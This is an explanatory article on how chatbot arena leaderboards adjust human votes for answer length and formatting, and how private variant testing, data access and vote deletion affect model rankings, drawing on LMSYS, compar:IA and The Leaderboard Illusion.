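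With this correction, the baseline model scored 41.9% with concise answers and 51.6% with detailed ones, a much narrower range than before. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Across 38 models, the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

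A developer could exploit the correction by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that clearly beat the baseline at a similar length. The model's bad answers would then all be short, and the regression would attribute its losses to length. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, and the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a small penalty on *φ* so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before length. This lowered the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

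Dubois and colleagues corrected an LLM judge's verdicts for length and checked the result against human votes, which had not been corrected for length. The corrected verdicts matched those votes better than the uncorrected ones had. This suggests that the LLM judge favoured length more than people did, but not that people were indifferent to it. Chatbot Arena's operators later corrected the human votes themselves, and had no higher standard to check the result against.

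### Style control

In August 2024 LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, Chatbot Arena's version of the idea. LMSYS was the research group behind the site. Style control adds four columns to the Bradley-Terry table, for the differences between the two answers in tokens, headers, bold passages and lists. If A is on the left and B on the right, the calculation becomes:

log odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + *γ*₁ × length + *γ*₂ × headers + *γ*₃ × bold + *γ*₄ × lists

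A single fit estimates the four *γ* coefficients and all the models' strengths. A model's adjusted rating is its strength in this fit, while its raw rating comes from a fit without the *γ* terms. Arena later used the same method to correct for the effect of a response appearing on the left in direct battles.

LMSYS measured each difference relative to the total:

(A − B) / (A + B)

| Tokens in A | Tokens in B | Plain difference | Normalised difference |
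|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 500 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.33 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.50 |

Twenty extra tokens are hardly noticeable in a 500-token answer but double the length of a 20-token one. The normalised difference can't exceed 1, however long the longer answer is. LMSYS then standardised the normalised differences so that one unit is one standard deviation across battles, which makes the coefficients for length and formatting comparable.

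The formula works less well for formatting because many answers have none. One header against none gives a normalised difference of 1, the same as twenty headers against none. If neither answer has a header, the formula would divide zero by zero, so Huang and colleagues set the difference to zero when they fitted their own version. They also removed code blocks before counting, so that Python comments, which start with a hash sign, weren't counted as headers.

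The fit gives each model its own strength, so the length coefficient comes mainly from differences between battles involving the same models. If A does better against B in the battles where A writes unusually long responses, the length coefficient goes up. The fit then applies that coefficient to lasting differences between models, so a model that usually writes more than its opponents loses rating points. The votes are evidence of what happens when a model writes more than it normally does, and applying the coefficient this way requires the substantial assumption that the same holds for a model that always writes a lot.

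### What a coefficient of 0.249 means

LMSYS's coefficient for length was 0.249. If models A and B are equally strong and A's answer is one standard deviation longer, A's log odds of winning are 0.249, so its odds are e^0.249, or 1.28, and its win rate is 56%. On the rating scale, this equals about 43 points (0.249 × 173.7), more than the 26 points between first and tenth place on Arena in November 2026.

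Now suppose A wins 60% of its battles against B, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. Its raw lead is 70 points. The adjustment subtracts 43 points, leaving 27, so A should win about 54% of battles in which the two answers have the same length and formatting.

LMSYS's announcement gives the effect of length per standard deviation, but not how much longer than its rival an answer must be to reach one standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.33, an answer twice as long as its rival would gain 43 points. The normalised difference cannot exceed 1, so even the longest answer would then gain at most about 130 points.

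LMSYS also fitted length and formatting separately.

| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when length is left out of the fit. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient then includes part of the effect of length. Leaving out formatting barely changes the coefficient for length. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant feature and formatting came second.

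The table below shows how some models' overall ranks changed. Several models could share a rank.

| Model | Raw | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

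The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell furthest, and Claude 3 Opus rose six places. Opus gained more from the formatting adjustment than from the length adjustment, probably because it used little markdown. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

LMSYS opened its announcement by asking why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. The adjusted ranking fits that experience better, but this is weak evidence that the adjustment is right, because the mismatch was the reason for making it.

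The adjustment brings ratings closer together when stronger models also write more. In the first round of Huang and colleagues' arena, it narrowed the spread of ratings among the ten competing models from 365 points to 208.

### From an option to the default

Arena first offered adjusted ratings as an extra view of its ranking. According to Huang and colleagues, they have been the default since May 2025. Other arenas have their own versions. Scale AI's, described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), also adjusts for how long each answer took to load.

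In August 2025, Arena went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings as the default for its web search ranking. It had noticed that style affected votes differently in web search than in ordinary chat, and wanted to study the difference before adjusting for style again.

That was a sensible decision, but the same concern applies within the text ranking. Its coefficients are averages over requests for code, poems, recipes and legal explanations, and extra length probably doesn't help equally in all of them. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from July 2025, found the coefficients fairly stable over time, which supports the average but doesn't show how well it fits each kind of request. Small arenas can't count on that stability. Huang and colleagues found a length coefficient of 0.17 in one round and 0.39 in the next.

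### What 137,000 French votes show

The most detailed study of these adjustments uses votes from compar:IA. Zilinskas and colleagues, one of whom works on the site, analysed 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations. Their formatting analysis covers 116 models, each with at least 100 battles.

Zilinskas and colleagues report how much the win odds change when the two answers differ by one standard deviation. For two otherwise evenly matched models, a 19% increase in win odds raises one model's win rate from 50% to 54.3%, or about 30 rating points. Their results aren't comparable with LMSYS's 0.249, because they used the plain difference between the answers, while LMSYS divided it by the total.

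| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The last column uses only the 127,092 battles with all the necessary measurements. Among those battles, the figure for bold was 20.4% before the fit included length and language, so the fall to 11.0% isn't due to the smaller sample.

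Answers with many headers usually have bold type and lists too. If only one of these features is fitted, its apparent effect includes the effects of the others. Fitting them together divides the combined effect among them, and each feature's share depends on what else is in the fit. The apparent effect of lists falls by nine tenths between the first column and the last, where the remaining 1.7% could be due to chance. Neither figure is the effect of adding a list to an otherwise unchanged answer.

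Zilinskas and colleagues also checked whether formatting features reinforce one another, for example whether bold type matters more under headings. They tested all ten pairs of features and found no reliable evidence that they do.

#### Length matters most in short answers

In the full fit, an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning (confidence interval 5.7% to 10.6%). This equals about 14 rating points, a smaller effect than that of bold type. The figure fell to 5.0% when the analysis included only randomly drawn pairs and excluded those users had chosen themselves.

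The average combines very different figures for shorter answers (44.6%) and longer ones (6.3%). If the models are otherwise evenly matched, these correspond to win rates of 59% and 51.5%. The typical answer had 691 tokens, or about 500 words, so most of the data comes from answers that were already fairly long.

This would be expected if length is a proxy for completeness, since very short replies are the most likely to leave something out. It also fits a simpler explanation, that voters notice 100 extra words when the other answer is short but not when it is long. Either way, the raw difference in tokens is a poor measure across the whole range of lengths. LMSYS's normalised difference should work better because it gives the same number of extra tokens more weight when both answers are short.

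#### Bold type matters less after a follow-up

Bold type raised win odds by 30.1% in battles where the user voted after a single prompt and by 7.4% in battles with at least one follow-up. When the fit also included length and language, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The effect of length fell much less, from 10.9% to 7.7%, and that drop could be due to chance.

Voters may rely on layout when they have little else to go on. After several exchanges, they have also seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have harder tasks or care more about content from the start. Only 11.3% of the battles had a follow-up, so the ranking mostly reflects votes cast after a single exchange, where bold type counts for more.

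The effect of formatting also depends on the kind of request. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted opening prompts by keyword, a rough method that left about a third of them unclassified. Bold type raised win odds by 38.9% for advice and 15.1% for writing, and had no clear effect for translation. Code blocks raised the odds by 13.1% for coding and lowered them by 6.1% for writing, which may be why they seem to have almost no effect overall.

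#### Large moves in the ranking

Adjusting for formatting alone left the order similar, with a correlation of 0.985 between raw and adjusted ratings, but some models moved a long way. Mistral Large (the December 2025 version) fell from 3rd to 24th, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When the adjustment also covered length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, whose responses are heavily formatted, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

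The live compar:IA ranking, which uses its own adjustment, changed even more. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th in the raw ranking and 1st in the adjusted one, while Mistral Medium went from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, although it surprisingly put the small, cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 4th and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro 27th.

The adjustment moves models far in the rankings, even though the features add little to the prediction of individual votes. The fit classified 63.5% of votes correctly with formatting alone, and 64.2% after length and all the language measures were added. Where dozens of models lie within a few points of one another, a small average advantage can move a model many places while hardly affecting any single vote.

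### Bias or quality

Suppose A's answers are one standard deviation longer than B's and A wins 56% of their battles. The table shows what follows in two cases.

| | A's extra text is padding that impresses voters | A's extra text is useful |
|---|---|---|
| A's win rate | 56% | 56% |
| Raw gap | 43 points | 43 points |
| Adjusted gap | 0 points | 0 points |
| Correct gap in substance | 0 points | 43 points |

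The adjustment gives the same result in both cases because the votes and word counts are the same, even though it removes a bias in the first case and a real difference in quality in the second. If half of the advantage comes from useful content, the correct gap is about 22 points, which neither ranking shows.

More votes would make the length coefficient more precise, but they would not show why length is associated with winning.

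The two groups who developed the method describe length differently. LMSYS treats it as a confounder, which distorts the comparison from outside. Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator, a step between cause and effect, because the model determines how long the answer is and the length then influences the judge. The second description fits better, since models do control how much they write. Removing a mediator removes part of what the model did, so someone has to argue that this part shouldn't count. That is fairly easy to argue when the judge is an LLM that can be swayed by padding, but harder when the judge is a person who wanted a thorough answer and got one.

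LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that a step-by-step explanation can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Adjusting for length in such cases penalises a model for explaining its reasoning.

Formatting can also be useful. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, highlighting and similar cues improved learning on average. If bold type helps a voter find the main point, it is reasonable for the voter to prefer it. However, the studies were about teaching materials, and participants weren't choosing between two answers.

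In the compar:IA data, models that used more bold type, lists and headers had higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. That could mean that better models organise their answers better or that formatting wins votes. The correlation was still 0.46 after the adjustment, so formatting seems to go with something else that voters like. However, the raw ratings come from the same votes, so they aren't an independent measure of quality.

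LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials on length and markdown. Such trials could distinguish between the two explanations, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one in September 2026.

### Do adjusted rankings match other tests better?

If the adjustment removed only superficial preferences, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of ability that don't depend on anyone's taste. Zilinskas and colleagues calculated rank correlations between three versions of the compar:IA ranking and seven such benchmarks, using only models they could match exactly.

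| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (broad ability) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
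| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting the ratings did not visibly improve their agreement with the seven benchmarks. The raw ranking agreed better than the formatting-adjusted one on all seven, and better than the fully adjusted one on six. Most of the differences are small, and every confidence interval includes zero. The comparisons cover many of the same models and all use the same votes, so seven results in the same direction are weaker evidence against chance than they would be if the benchmarks were independent.

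Huang and colleagues found a similar result on a smaller scale. Across the ten models in their arena, the correlation between benchmark progress and rating was 0.73 without the adjustment and 0.72 with it.

This is limited evidence. The comparison with the Epoch index leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that the live adjustment moves most. Neither adjusted version in the table exactly matches Arena's, which adjusts for length and formatting but not language. Benchmarks such as FrontierMath also test things that few visitors to compar:IA ask about, so a ranking could become a better guide to everyday answers without agreeing more closely with those benchmarks.

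The formatting-adjusted compar:IA ranking correlated slightly better with Arena's adjusted text ratings (0.808) than the raw ranking did (0.768), though the difference could be due to chance. Arena's ranking also comes from human votes, so closer agreement doesn't show that either ranking measures ability.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arena operators publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, explain what an adjustment removes, and present it as a choice, since the evidence doesn't show that the adjusted ranking is the correct one. This is good advice, and the gap between a model's two ranks is also useful. If a model is near the top of both, its position doesn't depend much on presentation. If it is 2nd in one and 28th in the other, someone choosing a model should read a few of its answers before relying on either rank.

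### What the adjustment leaves out

Style control covers four features, so a developer can still gain votes through anything else that voters like.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort models' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones in 63.7% of battles, and positive replies beat neutral ones in 58.6%. When LMArena added tone and emoji to its adjustment for length and formatting, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

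Tone appeared to matter much less than length in the fit. Its coefficients ranged from −0.043 for negative replies to +0.029 for very positive ones, compared with 0.238 for length. The cheerful replies may have won mainly because they were longer or came from stronger models. But the fit can also understate the effect of tone. If a model is cheerful in every reply, there is little variation for estimating the effect of cheerfulness, and the votes it wins by being cheerful can raise its rating as if it were a stronger model.

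Varied vocabulary is also associated with winning votes. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the share of different words in each stretch of 50. An answer one standard deviation more varied had 16.8% higher odds of winning, twice the increase for length and equivalent to about 27 rating points. The increase was nearly the same whether or not the user had written a follow-up. Varied wording may be a sign of specific, well-informed answers, or voters may just find it more impressive. The usual adjustments don't cover vocabulary, so a model with more varied wording keeps its advantage.

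Operators could adjust for more features, but for each one they would have to decide whether it counts as presentation or as part of the answer's quality. A friendly tone is part of good advice to someone who is upset, and precise technical words are part of a good explanation. Adjusting for everything that voters respond to, including correctness, would leave all the models with the same rating.

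Style control leaves developers some room to raise their ratings even through the features it covers, because it subtracts an average effect. In the compar:IA data, bold type went with 19% higher win odds overall but 38.9% higher odds in requests for advice. If those figures reflect what bold type does to votes, a developer who used it mainly in advice would gain roughly 27 rating points per standard deviation in those battles, after the adjustment. The same approach would work with length, by expanding very short replies and leaving long ones alone.

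The normalised difference creates another loophole for formatting. When the opposing answer has no headers, the measure is 1 whether a response has one header or ten. The adjustment therefore deducts the same number of points in both cases, so if voters like the extra nine headers, a model can gain votes by including them without a larger deduction.

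## Private testing and tuning for the arena

A developer can find out what voters like by testing several versions of a model on Arena before releasing one. Arena puts each unreleased version, or private variant, into ordinary battles under an anonymous name and gives the developer the scores. The developer can then release the version that did best, and the public never learns how the others scored.

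The winning version may have scored best because voters prefer it or because it was lucky in its battles. As new votes come in, its rating loses only the part that came from luck.

### The best of 27 scores

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants and each gets 1,000 votes in evenly matched battles. Each rating then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 11 points. On average, the highest of 27 such ratings is about two standard errors too high, so the top-scoring variant is rated about 22 points too high. That is nearly the whole gap between first and tenth place on Arena in November 2026.

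| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, 1,000 votes each | Average excess of the best score, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

New votes reduce the excess because they did not influence the developer's choice. If Arena adds 1,000 new votes to the original 1,000, the expected excess falls from 22 points to 11. After 9,000 new votes, it is about 2 points. If Arena drops the old votes instead, the excess disappears, although the new rating still has some random error.

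Now suppose the variants really differ, and their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best of the 27 scores will be about 46 points above the average variant's true rating. About 11 of those points are luck, and the other 35 will remain no matter how many new votes arrive. A rival that submits a single model 30 points better than the first developer's average variant would still end up behind.

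The 35 points reflect what voters actually prefer. But if the variants differ mainly in length, layout or tone, the developer has found the style that Arena's voters like, and the model may be no better at anything else.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how much private testing took place and who benefited. They combined several sources covering about two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers, including the first author, work at Cohere, whose models Chatbot Arena ranked. The paper discloses that they started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

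The platform's public data left out private variants. To find them, the researchers ran a program that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. In each battle, the program prompted the models for their identities and then submitted a tie vote. The site's filters discard such votes, so the program shouldn't have affected the ranking.

This turned up 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. The researchers found another 16 from Meta on the separate ranking for models that read images. They found none from academic labs.

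The counts rely on models' replies about their identity, which aren't always correct. LMArena's own experimental routers, which forward prompts to other companies' models, mostly identified themselves as ChatGPT. For two of Meta's 27 variants, the evidence was a single reply. But many of the others named Meta or its Llama models dozens of times, and LMArena didn't dispute the number in its published reply.

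#### How much private testing raises a score

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for the gain from private testing. Its summary of findings gives about 100 points for testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the paper's simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose spread the researchers had chosen. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank to zero as new votes came in.

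In an appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 17.7 points for the same case, 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. The table above gives 14. The estimates of 11, 14 and 18 points are close, so the two sides hardly disagree about how many points luck can add.

They disagree about variants that really differ. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the appendix gives an upper limit of about 56 points on the gain for 50 variants. A more exact calculation gives about 47 points, of which only 4 are luck. LMArena doesn't count the rest as bias, arguing in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

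LMArena is right that this part of the gain isn't a statistical error. Whether it is fair depends on whether every developer has the same chance to test several variants and select the best. LMArena replied that any developer could submit as many variants as the platform had room for, and that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It had also tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But in the same reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants, so a small lab that had read the earlier rules might not have known this was allowed.

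The 20-point spread is an assumption, and there is little evidence about the real spread. Singh and colleagues ran two small experiments on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

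LMArena pointed out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. The 17-point gap was indeed well within the margin of error of about 30. But a developer who publishes only the higher of two scores benefits from this noise. The two different versions scored 38 points apart, with a margin of about 34, so they probably did differ, though one pair of models can't show how much variants usually differ.

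#### Who receives the battles and prompts

Singh and colleagues also found that some developers' models appeared far more often than others'. On at least one day, a single Google model took part in 34% of the battles they collected, and so did one from OpenAI. The highest daily share for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

These figures exaggerate the usual differences, because each is a developer's highest share on any one day, chosen from many noisy daily samples of roughly 100 to 200 battles. OpenAI's 34% comes from 34 battles out of 100, on a day when GPT-4.5 was new. Still, chance can hardly explain a tenfold difference. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the largest companies tend to have several of them. This policy doesn't fully explain Google's 34%, which belonged to an unreleased model called "enigma" with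 no public rating.

Extra battles make a rating more precise but don't raise it directly. They are valuable because they give the developer more prompts. A developer that runs a model on its own servers sees every prompt the arena sends to the model. If another company hosts the model, the developer could ask for only 20% of the data from its battles.

By the paper's estimate, OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and another 41 models with fully open-source licences had received 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9%, not 8.8%, and that the smaller figure left out open-weight models such as Llama. But the paper's two categories add up to 38.6%, so the dispute is mainly over which models count as open. It does not affect the estimate that OpenAI and Google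 together had received about two fifths of the data.

Past prompts also help a developer predict future ones. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% if close paraphrases are included. A developer with a large sample from one month had therefore already seen some of the next month's prompts.

#### Training on arena data

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model to see how much arena data could help. They changed only the share of training examples that came from arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

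They compared the three models with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against the same opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%, which is equivalent to about 200 points on the rating scale. The MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit was specific to the arena and that models can overfit to it, improving on the test without improving more generally.

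LMArena fairly objected that ArenaHard differs from the arena. It uses a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge, whose preferences can differ from people's, so the 112% figure doesn't predict a gain in human votes. The experiment does show that training on arena data can lead a model to answer arena prompts in a way that GPT-4o prefers.

The evidence for overfitting is weaker, because a model can become a much better assistant without knowing more of the facts that MMLU tests. The arena data may have been better training material for conversation than Cohere's other data. A test on open-ended requests from people who don't use the arena would help settle this. If the model trained on arena data also did better on those requests, much of the improvement would be general.

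#### Models that disappear

The platform's public code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025. The platform had retired 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight ones and 89% of open-source ones. These shares are fairly close, so the lack of notice seems a stronger complaint than the imbalance between groups.

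Retiring a model can distort ratings when users' requests change. In one simulation, four models competed on two kinds of task, and the second kind became more common halfway through. One model, D, was weak on the first kind and strong on the second. When D left at the halfway point, it kept a low rating based mostly on the tasks it was bad at, and the ranking of the other models changed too. The researchers chose the win rates, so the simulation shows what could happen but not how often it does. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, and Arena now keeps a public list of them.

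Singh, Nan and colleagues maintained their main criticisms after LMArena's reply. Their slides for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference again presented four findings: private testing, unequal access to data, the risk of overfitting and unannounced retirements.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's 27 variants appeared in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. One of the new models, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked near the top. But Meta released a different version from the one that was ranked, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recounts in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*.

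The ranked version was called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. In a statement reproduced in Willison's *12 posts tagged "lm-arena"*, LMArena described it as a model customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could read the answers. It also added the downloadable version to the arena and promised to update its policy.

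The experimental version fell in the ranking when LMArena also adjusted for tone and emoji, so tone seems to have been part of its appeal.

More votes would not have corrected the rating, because voters did like the experimental version. But people choosing a model could assume the rating applied to the version they could download. Private testing doesn't cause this mismatch if the developer releases the version that won. Still, the case shows that a company was willing to tune a model specifically for votes, which makes it less likely that private variants differ only by chance.

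### The rules now

Arena's policy, last updated in April 2026, deals with luck and mismatched versions but still lets developers choose the best of many variants.

If a model collected its votes before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. In 2025 LMArena planned to use a similar label only when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The rule now covers every model tested before release, which is an improvement, but the policy no longer gives the number of new votes required. If Arena added 2,000 new votes to an original 1,000, the 22-point excess in the example would fall to about 7.

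The minimum for a listing has also fallen to 1,000 votes. LMArena's earlier policy was to test public models until they had 3,000 votes, or fewer if the confidence interval was narrow enough to separate a model from those ranked near it. Luck inflates the best of many scores by almost twice as much at 1,000 votes as at 3,000, so the preliminary label matters more.

The ranking includes only models that the public can use. A developer can list a model before its full release if it offers the model in Arena's one-model chat and publicly promises to release it fully within two weeks. The developer must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public version. A listed model must stay available for at least 30 days, which prevents a company from collecting a high score and then immediately withdrawing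 the model.

An identical model can still behave differently on Arena because the policy allows the developer to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. A developer could win votes by instructing the model to give friendly, well-organised answers, but someone who uses the same model without that prompt would get different answers.

Developers may still test several variants, as Arena's capacity allows, and may withdraw one before it has enough votes for a score. Arena reports the results to them privately and shares the conversations to help them improve their models. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting each developer to a fixed number of variants, such as three at a time, but Arena has adopted neither proposal.

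LMArena defended this approach in a 2025 statement quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site: "If pre-release testing and data helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences ..." This defense is reasonable if the voters resemble the model's eventual users and what they like is good for them.

LMArena had also answered that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases, so nobody can simply report the highest score from testing. This answer disappointed Willison, because a developer can still use the scores to choose which model to release. He asked for a note beside each leading model with the number of variants tested and their scores, so that readers could distinguish a developer whose variants all did well from one with a single high score among many mediocre ones. Developers could still test as much as they do now.

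### Selling evaluations to the companies being ranked

Arena's paid service, AI Evaluations, began in September 2025. It gives model developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. Annualised revenue, which projects the current rate over a full year, was $30 million when the company raised money in January 2026 and had reached $100 million by June. According to Constantin, the chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on how much customers use the service, so it isn't recurring like subscription income.

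The company raised $100 million in May 2025, then $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). In October 2026 it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures. Its annualised revenue was then more than $100 million, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

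Arena gets money from companies it ranks (TechCrunch, *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*), which raises the concern that it might hesitate to upset its largest customers. Sacra, an investment research firm, explains that Arena's revenue rises with the number of evaluation campaigns, battles, votes and prompts that a customer runs. If that includes tests of private variants, a limit of three per developer would reduce Arena's revenue. This does not show that Arena has changed a rating for a customer, and the sources above report no such case.

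Arena answers that customers pay for its neutrality. In its October funding announcement, quoted by IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), it said that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe and behaves as people expect in real use. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* explains that Arena has a commercial reason to stay neutral because its main asset is the ranking itself, while some competitors publish rankings to attract customers for other products, such as training data. A high rank is worth little to a developer if buyers think that ranks are for sale.

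Blind voting also makes it hard to sell a result directly. To favour a customer, Arena would have to use its own decisions, such as how often a model appears, which votes to discard or when to retire a rival. Outsiders can't fully check those decisions from the votes Arena publishes.

The commercial argument is most convincing as a reason to expect Arena not to favour one large developer over another. If Arena favoured OpenAI, then Google, Meta and Anthropic would all have reason to complain and the means to investigate. The argument is weaker for rules that suit all the large developers, since they can all afford to test many variants and benefit when their weaker scores stay private. These rules disadvantage university labs and small companies, which are unlikely to be important customers.

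## How stable the rankings are across votes, users and time

An arena ranking depends on which votes the site happened to collect, who cast them and when, even if no developer tuned its models for the arena. The published confidence intervals don't show how the ranking would change if different people voted, or if the same people became harder to please.

### How few votes can change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, researchers at MIT and IBM looked for the fewest votes they could delete from an arena's data to put a different model in first place. This is a worst case, since the deleted votes are the ones that matter most. Testing every combination would take too long, because 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs and each test requires recalculating the ratings.

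The researchers therefore took a shortcut. For two closely ranked models, they:

1. estimated how much the gap between the models would change if a given vote counted slightly less
2. deleted the votes that did most to keep the models in their current order
3. recalculated the ratings from the remaining votes to see whether the order had changed

Every reported change in ranking is real because the last step uses the exact calculation. But the search can miss a smaller set of votes that would produce the same change.

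Surprising results change a rating the most. If a model has a predicted 95% chance of winning, a loss moves its rating about 19 times as far as a win would.

Deleting two votes from a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change the top-ranked model. Two versions of GPT-4 held the first two places. The second-placed version moved into first after the removal of one loss to Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) and one to StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). GPT-5.1, used as a judge, rated both votes as atypical of what users would prefer.

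The result mainly shows that the two models were almost exactly tied. If a model has 4,000 votes, deleting one loss to an equal opponent raises its rating by less than a tenth of a point, and deleting a loss to a far weaker opponent raises it by about twice as much. Two deletions can therefore reverse only a tiny lead, one that would already be uncertain given the confidence intervals. But the intervals aren't a complete safeguard, because when the researchers tested rankings based on them, a small deletion in some arenas meant that a model was no longer the sole leader.

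| Data | Judges | Votes deleted to change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | LLM | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
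| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

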